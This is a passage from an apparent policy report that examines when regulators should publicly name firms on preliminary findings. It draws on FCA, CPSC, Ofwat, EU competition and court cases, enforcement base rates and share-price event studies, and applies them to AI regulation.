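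Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act is stricter. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, it must normally send the firm a summary and give it 15 days to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and releasing it is fair. If the firm disputes the accuracy and the agency still wants to publish, the firm gets another five days' notice, during which it can go to court. Exceptions apply to imminent hazards and to products the agency reasonably believes break its safety rules. When a firm has itself reported a possible hazard, as the law often requires, the agency has even less freedom to publish the report.

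The cost of such a delay depends on the harm. In the moderate-harm example, a warning prevents £300,000 of harm a month if the finding is right, so a 20-day consultation costs about £200,000, which is small compared with the £5 million mistake it might prevent. If the harm is severe, the same delay costs £20 million, which is why a rule like section 6(b) needs an exception for emergencies. The exception works only if officials are willing to use it on incomplete evidence.

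State laws on advanced AI also require firms to report problems to officials, but don't give the public access to the reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The office can share them with the governor, the legislature and other authorities, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary with the firms' names removed. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar reporting duty. Even without special protection for these reports, New York's general freedom of information law allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger lives or computer security.

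This secrecy probably makes firms more candid. It also means that a user could learn from California's summary that several models had serious incidents last year, but not which ones.

### Britain's test for naming a firm

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has unusually explicit rules on early disclosure, which differ by stage. They are in *ENFG 4 Publicity* (2025), a chapter of its enforcement guide.

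| Stage | What has happened | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | The FCA suspects a breach | No announcement, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Warning notice | The FCA proposes a penalty, and the firm can still respond | Publish a summary and name the firm, but not individuals |
| Decision notice | The FCA has decided, and the firm can go to an independent tribunal | Publish if the firm goes to the tribunal |
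| Final notice | The case is over | Publish |

A warning notice is therefore a preliminary finding, and the FCA normally publicises it. When it does, the FCA must state that the notice isn't final and explain how the firm can contest it. A firm that wants to stay anonymous needs clear and convincing evidence that publication would do it disproportionate damage, such as insolvency. The FCA won't consider arguments at this stage that it is wrong on the merits. In the publication formula, it considers evidence about C but not about p, because it formed its view of p when it issued the notice.

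The FCA's power to publish covers only disciplinary warning notices, not notices that propose purely protective measures, such as cancelling a firm's permission to do business. This limit is odd if early publicity is mainly meant to warn customers.

The rules are much tighter during an investigation. The FCA announces an investigation only if circumstances are exceptional and an announcement is desirable for one of five purposes, which include protecting consumers, preventing widespread malpractice and bringing witnesses forward. It must also consider the harm to the firm. It can announce an investigation without naming anyone if it wants to educate the public or encourage other firms to comply. The FCA kept the exceptional circumstances test after abandoning a proposal to announce more investigations.

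The Claims Protection Agency, a claims management company that signed up people who might be owed compensation for unfair car loans, challenged the test in the case first known as CIT v FCA. The FCA suspected that the company exaggerated how much people would get, pestered them, and failed to tell them that they could claim for free. *R (Claims Protection Agency Limited) v. The Financial Conduct Authority* (Medvinskaia, Samuels and Sheridan, 2026) describes how the FCA's investigators changed their recommendation. They first recommended an anonymous announcement, because many claims companies were doing similar things and naming this one had no obvious benefit. The official in charge then asked them to consider the company's existing customers, who might be about to hand over 30% of a payout much smaller than they expected. Those customers could reconsider if they knew about the investigation,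 so the investigators recommended naming the company.

The company had already agreed to stop taking new customers and withdraw its advertising, so naming it would do little for people who hadn't signed up. But an anonymous announcement would not have told existing customers that they were affected. Mr Justice Fordham considered this enough to defeat the company's argument that the decision was unreasonable.

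He also accepted that an investigation is exceptional only in comparison with other investigations, so the FCA can't justify an announcement by saying the suspected conduct was serious enough to investigate. He accepted that the FCA also needs a reason to name the firm, beyond its reasons for announcing the investigation. An AI regulator that adopted this test couldn't name a developer merely because AI is risky. It would have to explain what users of that particular model could do with the information.

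Fordham found some of the FCA's reasoning weak. He upheld its decision to name the company because judges in these cases ask whether a regulator acted lawfully and reasonably, and leave the choice to the regulator. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the FCA was allowed to name the company, but weak evidence that it should have.

The challenge kept the company anonymous for four months. The FCA told it on 1 September 2025 that it would announce the investigation. On 10 September, the FCA promised not to name the company before an urgent hearing, according to the High Court's *CIT -v- Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). The company lost in October and failed to get permission to appeal in December, but it stayed anonymous until 2 January 2026. It had to pay the FCA £32,000 in costs, according to 2 Hare Court (2025), a set of barristers' chambers. A large AI developer would find such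 a delay well worth that sum, even if it expected to lose.

The announcement had to list the company's trading names, including Martin's Tips and Karen's Claims. Customers might not otherwise have recognised the firm. AI regulators will often face the same problem, because someone who uses a homework app or a bank's chatbot may not know whose model it runs on.

The FCA has since named a second claims company, Consultation Claims Limited, over allegations that it signed people up without their consent and that some signatures were forged. Naming this company is harder to justify as a warning. When the FCA told the company in May 2026 that it would announce the investigation, the company had already written to all its customers offering to let them leave for free, and the FCA had let it take on new business again. Under the American health department's rule, the company could have argued that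 it had already stopped. The FCA answered that people who didn't know they had been signed up could now complain.

### Asking a court to stop publication

A firm that hears about a forthcoming announcement can ask a court for an injunction. In Britain the request will probably fail, even if the regulator's finding is only preliminary.

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, began investigating South East Water in November 2023. It provisionally concluded that the company had failed to maintain key equipment, contributing to supply problems that affected 286,645 customers. In February 2026 it told the company it was about to publish a 240-page proposed decision. The company asked the High Court for an injunction to stop publication until a court could hear its full challenge, and lost (*South East Water Ltd v Water Services Regulation Authority*, 2026).

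The judge, Mr Justice Chamberlain, started from the public's right to receive information, which is part of freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Britain's Human Rights Act, a court can't block publication before trial unless the applicant is likely to show that publication should not be allowed. "Likely" normally means more likely than not, though a court may accept a lower likelihood if the consequences would be very severe. Case law also requires compelling reasons or exceptional circumstances. Courts have occasionally found them, as in 2016, when a judge temporarily stopped the schools inspectorate from publishing a critical report on a school.

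South East Water argued that publication could cost it its investment-grade credit rating and start a "doom spiral" in which it could no longer borrow. The judge accepted that publication might do some harm, but didn't think the harm would be grave or irreparable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Compelling Evidence Of Harm Needed When Seeking To Restrain Publication* (2026) reports that he also objected in principle to an order that would withhold the information from investors. If the finding was right, some of the money the company stood to lose would have come from lenders who would not have lent had they known about it. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofwat and Open Justice* (2026) points out that if the judge had blocked publication, customers would have waited at least another four months to hear about the proposed decision, and the court would have had to hear the whole challenge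 in private. Loveday's *Court refuses to block publication* reports that after the ruling Ofwat published its proposals, which included a £22 million fine, and invited comments until 13 April.

Ofwat had treated the company more fairly than this summary might suggest. Before July 2025, it had privately sent the company an earlier draft of the preliminary finding and considered its detailed reply. It published the finding only after this exchange. An AI regulator could do the same when the danger isn't urgent, though this would delay publication somewhat.

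The courts apply the same reasoning to a decision under appeal. The Competition and Markets Authority fined a car park operator £473,000 for failing to answer a request for information, which the company said it had mistaken for a phishing email. The company appealed and asked the court to keep its name out of the published notice until the appeal ended. Mrs Justice Eady refused in the High Court's *Euro Car Parks Limited v Competition & Markets Authority* (2026). She pointed out that a notice about an unnamed parking company would cast suspicion on its competitors. She also agreed with the authority that the public has as much right to know about a decision that is later overturned as about one that is upheld.

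In both cases the judges quoted an earlier ruling by Chamberlain. He reasoned that a regulator can tell readers a challenge is pending and that a fair-minded observer would take this into account, though he accepted that some people would not suspend judgement. The legal test depends on how a reasonable person ought to read an announcement, which may be quite different from how customers and investors read it.

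### Does the presumption of innocence protect companies?

The presumption of innocence requires the state to treat an accused person as innocent until it proves guilt. It limits what officials can say before a criminal trial as well as governing the trial itself. In *Allenet de Ribemont v France* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that France had violated the principle when senior police officers told a press conference that a man they had just arrested was one of the instigators of a murder. The court accepted that the authorities could inform the public about an investigation if they did so with discretion and circumspection.

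The presumption of innocence also gives companies some protection. EU courts apply it in competition cases that can end in fines, so it would presumably apply to fines under the AI Act. In 2000 the EU's lower court criticised the European Commission for letting the press learn of a planned fine on Volkswagen before the Commission had formally decided. But the court refused to annul the decision on that ground, because nothing suggested that it would have been different without the leak. In 2007, in the Pergan case, the same court stopped the Commission from publishing statements that a chemical company had joined a cartel. The company had no decision it could challenge, because the Commission had run out of time to act against it.

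Individuals are better protected than firms. The EU's 2016 directive on the presumption of innocence, which bars officials from publicly referring to suspects as guilty, covers only natural persons. The FCA normally names firms but not individuals in warning notices, because it thinks the harm to an individual usually outweighs the benefit of early transparency. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that damage to reputation alone does not violate the right to due process. The police had circulated the plaintiff's photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters", although no court had convicted him.

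For AI regulators, the presumption of innocence mostly affects wording. The Commission can say it "suspects that the provider failed to assess this risk", but saying "the provider ignored the risk" may conflict with the presumption. The presumption matters less for technical findings, because a statement that a model helped testers break into a computer doesn't accuse anyone of an offence.

### Paying for a wrong warning

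Technical statements can still make a government liable. In January 2001 a Finnish labour safety official said on television that certain vehicle lifts might be dangerous. Their Italian manufacturer, AGM-COS.MET, sued him and the Finnish state. Because the lifts had been certified under EU machinery rules, member states had to presume them safe unless they followed a formal procedure for restricting them.

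The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2007, in case C-470/03, that the state is responsible for an official's remarks if the audience can reasonably suppose that the official is speaking with the authority of the office. If so, the official's description of certified lifts as dangerous was an obstacle to trade within the EU and could entitle the manufacturer to damages. The state could not use the official's freedom of expression as a defence. EU law also allowed, but did not require, national courts to hold the official personally liable.

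Under the ruling, an official who discusses an AI model in an interview can't make a warning unofficial just by calling it a personal opinion, if viewers would reasonably take it as the government's position. But the case depended on the certification. The AI Act has a similar system of conformity marking for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models, so providers of those models would find it harder to use this argument. To get damages for a statement by the Commission itself, a provider would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect providers.

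In 1985 the authorities in Stuttgart, Germany, publicly warned of noodles made with spoiled liquid egg and named the manufacturer Birkel. The courts held the state of Baden-Württemberg liable, and the state eventually paid the company about 13 million Deutschmarks. German officials became wary of naming food companies. In 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court was more permissive in a case about a published list of contaminated wines. It held that the state may inform the public before all the facts are settled if it has investigated as carefully as the circumstances allow and points out the remaining uncertainty. This standard would suit AI well because it requires care and candour from a regulator that can't yet be certain.

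American firms have a weaker claim because the federal law that allows people to sue the government for damages excludes claims for libel and misrepresentation. After the cranberry warning of 1959, the growers went to Congress instead. Of the berries tested, 33.6 million pounds were cleared and a little over 300,000 pounds, less than 1%, were found to be contaminated, but most of the crop had gone unsold over the holidays. Through what Gellhorn calls enormous political pressure, 1,215 growers obtained a total of about $8.5 million. A small AI company without political support in Congress could not count on the same treatment.

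A public correction costs less than compensation, but regulators don't always issue one. The FTC, for example, publicised its accusation against Zerex antifreeze at a news conference. A year later it concluded that the product did stop leaks as advertised, and that the manufacturer had withdrawn the damaging formula before the complaint. The agency dropped its most serious charges without holding another news conference, and the press took little notice.

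Some rules now address how regulators correct or update their early announcements. Under section 6(b), the American product safety agency must retract inaccurate information in a manner equivalent to the original disclosure. The FCA undertakes to make clear on its website when a published warning notice no longer applies, either in a separate notice, if the firm consents, or in a note at the top of the original. It still expects to leave notices online for at least six years. The AI Act regulation is less helpful to a provider that has been cleared. The European Commission must close the case by a formal decision, but the regulation does not require it to publicise that decision, even if the opening of the case was widely reported.

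## Enforcement records: how often early suspicions are confirmed

To use the publication formula, a regulator has to estimate p, the probability that its finding is right. The best first estimate is the base rate, which is how often similar suspicions have proved right. The regulator can then adjust it for the evidence in the case. Suppose 44% of investigations end in enforcement action, and investigators find an internal email three times as likely to exist at a guilty firm as at an innocent one. The probability of guilt rises to 70%. If the base rate were 10%, the same email would raise it to only 25%.

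The base rate also depends on the stage of the case. A regulator opening an investigation may have little more than a complaint, but by the time it reaches a preliminary finding it has read the documents and dropped the weakest cases. If it opens 100 cases, drops 50 before the preliminary finding and 10 afterwards, 40% of its investigations succeed, compared with 80% of its preliminary findings. Most available figures are for investigations, so they probably understate how often preliminary findings are confirmed.

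### The FCA's plan to name more firms

In February 2024 the FCA proposed to announce more of its investigations. Under its exceptional circumstances test, it had announced only one or two a year. The new test would be whether an announcement was in the public interest, with no presumption either way.

The FCA (2024) explained its reasons in a letter to a House of Lords committee. It argued that if it had spoken earlier about weak controls against money laundering at some firms, others could have fixed similar weaknesses before they got worse. Whistleblowers complained that it wouldn't tell them whether it was investigating, and Members of Parliament sent it about 650 letters a year, many about particular firms. Other British regulators were already more open. The Competition and Markets Authority, for example, named 17 firms as newly under investigation in the year to March 2024.

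The FCA's *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024) added four past cases in which naming the firm might have helped. The most persuasive concerns the British Steel pension scheme. In 2018 the FCA began investigating firms that had advised steelworkers to transfer their pensions, and it found that 46% of those who transferred had received unsuitable advice. Steelworkers repeatedly asked whether they could trust their advisers, but the FCA named none of the firms under investigation. An announcement would have done little for new customers, because the firms were already under public restrictions, but it could have prompted existing clients to check the advice they had received.

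The other cases concerned a Citigroup trading error that disrupted European stock markets, PwC's failure to report a suspected fraud at a company it audited, and a payments firm in the Coinbase cryptocurrency group. In those cases the FCA mostly hoped to reassure the public or deter other firms, which is a weaker reason to accuse someone early.

All four cases ended in enforcement, but the FCA had looked for examples only among cases with a public outcome, so they can't show how many innocent firms it would have named. In another example from the same document, the FCA announced related investigations into five firms in 2016, including Prudential and Scottish Widows, and later closed all five without action. Five related cases are too few for a base rate, but they show that the risk of naming innocent firms was real.

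Financial firms objected strongly to the plan. The Lords committee asked the FCA in April 2024 to pause its consultation, but the FCA ignored the request, according to Freshfields' *FCA publicity consultation*. In November the FCA proposed a softer version of the plan.

| | February 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the firm | 1 business day | 10 business days to object, then 2 more before publication |
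| Harm to the firm | Not a listed factor, though the FCA said it would consider it | Central to the decision |
| Risk to confidence in the market | Not a listed factor | A listed factor against publishing |
| Investigations already open | Covered by the new test | Only confirmed if already public |

The FCA also said that if it still needed to establish the basic facts, it would probably not consider an announcement until a review three months into the investigation. Some weak cases would therefore have been dropped before they became public.

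The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee was not persuaded. In *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way to regulate* (2025), its chairman, Lord Forsyth, pointed out that investigations took three to four years on average and that 56% ended with no further action, so half of the firms investigated could suffer unfair damage to their reputations. The committee also criticised the FCA for refusing to publish a cost-benefit analysis.

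On 12 March 2025 the FCA abandoned the public-interest test for regulated firms, citing a "lack of consensus" (Insurance Times, 2025). According to CMS's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations*, it kept some smaller changes that let it more readily announce investigations into suspected unauthorised businesses, confirm investigations that others have already made public, and describe cases without naming anyone.

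The retreat may not have made much difference. Between June 2025 and April 2026 the FCA opened 33 enforcement operations, each of which can cover several firms or people. It named the subjects of five, and in three of those it only confirmed an investigation reactively. It announced two more, into home and travel insurers, without naming the firms, and told the Lords it might have named them under the abandoned test, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA letter to Financial Services Regulation Committee on lessons learned* (2026).

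### What the 56% figure measured

In the hearing recorded in the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee's *FCA enforcement guidance consultation* (2024), a member asked Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, whether two-thirds of investigations produced no action. Rathi said that this was historically correct, but that the share had fallen to "around 56%" and he expected it to reach about a third. The letter of April 2024 and the FCA's *Enforcement data*, published in July 2026, give figures for the years before and after.

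| Financial year | Unit | Closed | Enforcement action | Other action | No further action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | Investigations | 153 | 28 (18%) | 21 (14%) | 104 (68%) |
| 2024/25 | Operations | 81 | 34 (42%) | 5 (6%) | 42 (52%) |
| 2025/26 | Operations | 36 | 20 (56%) | 0 | 16 (44%) |

By coincidence, 56% of cases now end in enforcement. Some of the improvement may come from counting operations instead of people. An operation investigating five people that leads to one fine counts as one success, whereas the older method could count it as one success and four failures.

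Even the correct figure for 2024 was a poor guide to the firms the FCA would have named. Of its 500 open investigations in March 2024, 336 were into individuals, whom it did not plan to name, and 79 were into unregulated firms, where the plan was much less controversial. Only 85 were into regulated or listed firms, and the figures do not include a separate failure rate for that group.

The FCA also did not plan to name every regulated firm it investigated. It reviewed 15 such cases that were not yet public and thought it might have named the firms in seven. Six of the seven had already faced public supervisory measures or earlier enforcement, so the evidence against them was probably stronger than average. Forsyth's estimate that half would suffer unfairly depends on the named cases being no stronger than the rest. But to answer him, the FCA needed a success rate for the kind of case it wanted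 to announce, and it never produced one.

The failure rate is also high because the FCA deliberately dropped old cases. It closed around 100 investigations without action after 2023 to concentrate on fewer, more important ones, according to Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond* (2026). The closure rate in such a year mostly reflects how many old cases the FCA dropped, so it is a poor predictor of outcomes for new cases, which had to pass a stricter test before the FCA opened them.

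But it is too early to calculate a reliable rate for the new cases, because cases that end without action tend to close sooner. Among the cases that closed in 2023/24, those without action had taken 37 months on average and those with enforcement action 57 months. The FCA's *Information on civil and criminal investigations* (2026) reports that the FCA opened 37 criminal, civil or "dual-track" operations between March 2023 and February 2026, where "dual-track" means that more than one kind of action was possible. It had closed four without action and none with enforcement, and the other 33 were still open, so counting only closed cases would give an enforcement rate of zero. Purely regulatory cases can be much faster. The FCA fined Starling Bank, for example, after 14 months. A fair base rate would require following all the cases opened in one year until the last of them closed, which could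 take more than five years.

Forsyth's other figure, the length of investigations, doesn't clearly count against publication. In the moderate-harm example, lengthening adjudication from 12 months to 42 lowers the publication threshold from 58% to 28%, because a warning can prevent harm for longer. At that threshold, a regulator could justify announcing its investigations even if only a third of them succeeded. But this assumes that a false accusation costs the firm £5 million however long it lasts. If the loss grows in proportion to the delay, the threshold stays at 58%. The Lords were right to worry about an innocent firm spending three years under public suspicion, but if regulators don't publish, a guilty firm's customers go unwarned for just as long.

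### European competition cases

The European Commission seems to drop far fewer of its competition cases. Ocepek cites Dethmers and Blondeel's count of 50 abuse-of-dominance cases, in which a powerful company is suspected of using its position to harm competition. The Commission abandoned seven (14%) after investigating. Cases lasted 61 months on average, even longer than at the FCA.

The other 86% can't all be counted as cases where the Commission was right, because it can close a competition case by accepting binding promises from the company without deciding whether the company broke the law. Courts can also overturn its decisions many years later, so a case counted as confirmed may have to be reclassified. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but a court annulled the fine in 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld the annulment in 2024.

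The two regulators also choose their cases differently. The Commission usually does substantial work before it opens formal competition proceedings, whereas the FCA's chairman told the Lords that it had historically investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door". The Commission's 14% may therefore be closer than the FCA's figures to a failure rate for preliminary findings, although it doesn't measure exactly that.

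There are examples but no good estimate of how often preliminary findings themselves are confirmed. The Commission made three provisional objections to X in July 2024 and upheld all three when it fined the company €120 million in December 2025. By contrast, none of the ICO's provisional findings against Snap led to a penalty.

### Right about the breach, wrong about the size

A regulator can be right that a firm broke the law and still badly misjudge how serious the case is. In July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.4 million after hackers stole customers' personal and payment details. A day later it said it intended to fine the hotel group Marriott £99.2 million after hackers got into a database of guest records. In October 2020 it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million, which was 89% and 81% less than it had proposed, although it still concluded that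 both companies had failed to protect people's data.

The pandemic explains little of the difference, although it had devastated airlines and hotels by then. In its penalty notices, the ICO took only £4 million off each fine for the pandemic's effects. Before applying any discounts, it had lowered its starting points to £30 million for British Airways and £28 million for Marriott. The ICO had based the fine it first proposed for British Airways on an unpublished internal procedure that linked fines to turnover. British Airways objected to the procedure, and the ICO did not rely on it in the final decision.

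Both cases would count as successes in a table of confirmed and unconfirmed findings, but anyone who judged the seriousness of the breaches by the announced fines would have been badly misled. The figures would have become public even if the ICO had said nothing, because both companies told their investors about them. But the size of a provisional fine was of little use to customers who wanted to know whether their card details were safe, and a regulator can usually describe the suspected fault without giving a figure.

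Errors in magnitude matter more when the regulator is estimating danger. If it overstates the monthly harm from a faulty chatbot ninefold, roughly the error in the British Airways fine, the true threshold for publicising in the moderate-harm example is 93% instead of 58%. Publicising the fault could then have been a mistake even if the fault exists.

### Why closure is not proof of innocence

Lord Eatwell, a member of the Lords committee who used to run Jersey's financial regulator, said his agency often dropped cases because the firm had fixed the problem. He guessed this explained many of the FCA's closures too. Rathi agreed that this happened, but thought such cases were few, because most regulated firms had already had a year or two to fix problems before the FCA opened an investigation. He also said some investigations into organised crime were so difficult that the FCA might never gather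 enough evidence.

Nobody knows how many cases closed without action involved a real breach, but the number could change p a good deal. In 2025/26 the FCA took action in 20 of the 36 operations it closed. If a quarter of the other 16 involved real misconduct, its suspicions were right 67% of the time rather than 56%. If half did, the figure is 78%. Settlements by firms that had done nothing wrong would lower the figure.

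Publicity would also change the record. A regulator that must announce its investigations may open fewer weak ones, which would raise the base rate. In November 2024 the FCA promised that, under its new policy, it would report each year how many announced cases it had later dropped. Such a report would encourage officials to choose cases carefully, but it could also make them reluctant to drop bad ones. Either way, a larger share of announced cases would end in enforcement, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was the cause. Rathi warned that aiming for no failures at all would lead investigators to avoid the hardest cases.

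An announcement can also produce the evidence that proves a case. The Serious Fraud Office announced an investigation into a group of companies called Raedex and asked investors to fill in a questionnaire. The case later reached the criminal courts, though it is hard to know whether it would have done so without the publicity. When the Lords asked for evidence that naming firms brings whistleblowers forward, Rathi could offer only a survey in which whistleblowers complained about the FCA's silence, and his own account of a case in which others came forward after press coverage.

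Enforcement of the EU's AI Act is too new to have a base rate. The Commission gained the power to enforce it against general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December were still in preparation. Rates from other kinds of enforcement are of limited help. The FCA's latest rate, 56%, is just below the 58% threshold for moderate harm, while the Commission's 86% in competition cases, if taken at face value, is far above it. Both rates also come mainly from disputes about what a company did, whereas many AI cases will depend on what a model can do. A second team can often repeat a test of a model within weeks, so regulators could record how often the second test confirms the first. That would give them a useful base rate for technical findings years before the courts have decided enough cases to provide one for legal findings.

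## Share-price studies of investigations, warning letters and recalls

Enforcement records help a regulator estimate how likely it is to be right. Share prices give a rough estimate of what a mistaken announcement would cost a listed firm, because investors usually react to bad news within hours. In studies of competition raids, warning letters, recalls and financial investigations, the average fall is mostly between 1% and 5%. It is much less clear how much of that loss an innocent firm recovers.

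### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return when news came out with the return it would probably have had otherwise. Suppose a firm's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day a regulator announces an investigation, the market rises 0.5%, so the shares should rise 0.6%, but they fall 1.9%. The difference, −2.5%, is the abnormal return. For a firm worth €10 billion, that is a loss of €250 million relative to its expected value.

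Researchers estimate the normal relationship from an earlier period. Langus, Motta and Aguzzoni (2010), in *The effect of EU antitrust investigations and fines on a firm's valuation*, used 101 trading days ending about six weeks before each event. They then added up each firm's abnormal returns over the days around the news, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react, and averaged the totals across firms.

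The averaging matters because share prices move for many reasons. Suppose a typical firm's abnormal return varies by about 2% from day to day. A 1% fall in one firm's shares on the day of an announcement is then weak evidence that the announcement had an effect. With 100 firms, the random variation in the average is only 0.2%, so an average fall of 1% almost certainly reflects the announcements. Longer windows catch more leaks but also more random variation, which for a single firm grows to about 11% over 31 days.

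The choice of window can change the result a lot. Langus and colleagues found that a surprise inspection lowered a firm's share price by 1.1% over three days but 4.8% over 31 days. The longer window includes falls well before the inspection, when nobody outside the regulator should have known about it. The researchers searched the Financial Times for leaks, found none, and could not explain the early falls. They suggested a loss of 1.9%, from a seven-day window, as the more cautious estimate.

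### European competition cases, from raid to appeal

European competition cases suit this method because each one produces several pieces of news. The Commission generally doesn't announce that it has started looking at a firm, so investors often first hear of a case when officials arrive for a surprise inspection, or "dawn raid". The Commission then issues a statement of objections, which is its preliminary finding, and later a decision, which is often appealed.

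*The impact of European antitrust policy* (Günster and van Dijk, 2016) covers 253 companies in 118 cases between 1974 and 2004. Share prices fell almost 5% around the raid and 2% around the decision, and rose by up to 4% when an appeal succeeded. The raids and decisions together took €24 billion off the companies' value. Prices moved more when newspapers covered a case more heavily, which suggests that publicity itself causes some of the loss, though newspapers probably also write more about the worst cases.

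Langus and colleagues revised their study over several years. The table shows the three versions alongside the other two studies.

| Study | Raid | Decision | Successful appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langus and colleagues, 2007 draft | −2% | −3.3% | +2% |
| Langus and colleagues, 2010 draft | −1.9% to −4.8% | −3.6% | +1% to +1.9% |
| Langus and colleagues, 2013 article | −2.9% | −3.6% | No significant effect |
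| Günster and van Dijk | Almost −5% | −2% | Up to +4% |
| Ocepek | No robust effect | −1.3% to −5.6% | No robust effect of court rulings |

The losses from raids and decisions are fairly consistent across the versions. The gain from winning in court, however, was about 2% in the 2007 draft but no longer statistically significant in the article published in 2013, which included cases up to 2009.

Langus and colleagues tested the statement of objections separately and found no significant effect on share prices. This result, reported in a footnote to the 2010 draft, is the one most relevant to preliminary findings. They had expected it because they regarded the statement as largely procedural, with little new information for investors. In many of these cases, investors had already learned from the raid that the firm was in trouble.

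A regulator that has already announced a case may therefore do the firm little further harm by publishing its preliminary finding. Investors in X and Meta, for example, had known about the Commission's cases for months or years when its preliminary findings came out. If the preliminary finding is the first public news of the case, it will probably do as much damage as a raid.

The reaction also depends on how much investors fear the regulator. Langus and colleagues estimate that a raid cost a firm 2.2% over 31 days in cases decided before 1998, and 6.3% in later cases, after the Commission had raised its fines and courts had begun to uphold more of its decisions. But in 18 cases of abuse of dominance, Ocepek found that firms lost more from the Commission's decisions before May 2004 than from later ones, even though the later fines were larger.

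Ocepek's dominance cases are probably a better guide to AI than the other samples, because in such cases the firm and the regulator often disagree about whether the conduct was wrong. About four-fifths of the observations in the 2010 draft come from cartels, which are secret and clearly illegal. In Ocepek's study, only the Commission's decision had a robust effect. The loss was 1.3% over two days and 5.6% in a window that began 20 days earlier, so investors seem to have anticipated the decision. He had data on only five raids, too few to show whether raids matter in these cases.

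A raid can also affect how investors treat later news. *Dawn Raids and Their Effect on the Stock Market* (2023) covers 373 observations of listed firms in cartel cases between 2001 and 2022. Shares in firms that the Commission had raided fell about 2% in the run-up to the decision, while shares in the other firms showed no such fall. The study attributes the difference to investors learning of the case through media coverage of the raid. Another possibility is that the Commission raided the firms with the most to hide.

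Results also varied widely between firms. Langus and colleagues found an average loss of 1.9% over seven trading days after raids, but only five firms had a statistically significant fall, and two had a significant rise.

### When British regulators name a firm

During the dispute over its plan to name more of the firms it investigates, the FCA examined how share prices reacted when four firms told investors between 2021 and 2024 that it was investigating them. It reported that none of the prices had fallen by more than 1.0%.

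Helme and Middleton criticised this estimate in *Increased transparency in enforcement*, written for the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Three of the four firms had disclosed the investigation in their annual reports, often hundreds of pages in, where investors had plenty of other information to react to. The FCA also left out a fifth firm, whose shares fell 27.7%, because the firm announced solvency problems in its consumer credit business at the same time. Leaving it out was defensible, since nobody can tell how much of the fall each piece of news caused, but four firms are too few to show much.

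Grant Thornton's economists examined 26 announcements between 2020 and 2024 in which the Competition and Markets Authority named a listed firm it was investigating. Share prices fell by an average of 0.8% within a day and 1.7% within three days, and the largest fall was 8.4%. Helme and Middleton call these estimates preliminary and simplistic. They also cite a study that found an average fall of 6.0% across 157 investigations announced by China's securities regulator.

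They then applied this range to a firm worth £51 billion, the average for the five largest listed firms that the FCA regulates, and got a loss of between £0.4 billion and £3.1 billion. Even the lower figure is 80 times the £5 million cost of a false accusation in the threshold examples, so a regulator would need a much larger expected benefit to justify an announcement about a very large firm.

The British sample has an advantage over the European ones because it starts from announced investigations and so includes firms that the regulator later clears. But it covers only the first few days, and Helme and Middleton say they did not measure whether prices recovered when an investigation found nothing.

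### Whether clearing a firm restores its value

In theory, a firm's market value should recover fully if the firm is cleared. Suppose a company is worth €10 billion if it is innocent and €9 billion if it loses its case. After a raid, investors think it has a 50% chance of losing, so its value falls to €9.5 billion. A decision against it raises that chance to 80%, and its value falls to €9.2 billion. If a court then clears the company completely, its value should return to €10 billion, a rise of almost 9%.

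The European studies found rises of 0% to 4%. Such small rises could mean that the accusation did lasting damage, but Langus and colleagues offer other explanations. Courts mostly annulled decisions on procedural grounds or because they disagreed about the fine, and a firm that wins this way probably still can't go back to the profitable practice. The researchers also counted a ruling as an annulment if it cut the fine by more than half. Even a firm that wins on the substance doesn't get back its legal costs or the time its managers spent on the case. Investors may also have expected some of the victories, in which case part of the recovery came before the ruling.

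The recovery can also come too late to help shareholders who sold in a panic. In one cartel case, the Commission raided BASF, Bayer and several other chemical companies in November 1983 and fined them in December 1988. A court annulled the fines in April 1995, more than 11 years after the raid.

The European samples include only cases in which the Commission found an infringement. They can't show what happens to the firms that matter most here, those the Commission raided before dropping the case.

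Solomon and Soltes (2021), in *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?*, avoided this problem by using confidential Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) records of all the agency's financial fraud investigations. Investors normally learn of such an investigation only if the firm discloses it or the SEC takes action. With these records, Solomon and Soltes could compare firms that disclosed an investigation with firms that did not, and look separately at firms the SEC never charged.

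Among firms that were never charged, those that disclosed an investigation did 11.7% worse over the following year than those that did not. Firms that disclosed were also more likely to face a shareholder class action, and returns were worse when the disclosure was more prominent. Chief executives who disclosed an investigation were 14% more likely to leave. Today's General Counsel's *Moral* reports that an earlier draft covered 618 investigations at 587 firms, that only 25% of the investigations ended in enforcement action, and that the gap in returns was 6.7% after two months.

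This is the best available evidence that vindication doesn't repair the damage, but it doesn't prove that disclosure caused all of the loss. Firms chose whether to disclose, and a company's lawyers are more likely to recommend it when the problem looks serious, so some of the disclosing firms may have been in worse shape from the start. Others may have broken the rules without leaving enough evidence for a charge. An earlier summary of the research, the University of Sydney's *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?* (2019), also notes that investors have some ability to identify which investigations will lead to sanctions.

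Even if disclosure caused only a third of the gap, it cost these firms almost 4% of their value, which is more than most of the short-window studies find. The loss also grew over months, whereas event studies usually assume that prices adjust almost at once. Lawsuits and changes of management would explain a slow decline, which a study that stops three days after an announcement would miss.

An announcement by the regulator could do more or less harm than one by the firm. The regulator's would probably be more prominent, and a firm can choose its words and timing to reduce the harm. But investors may read a voluntary disclosure as a sign that the firm expects trouble.

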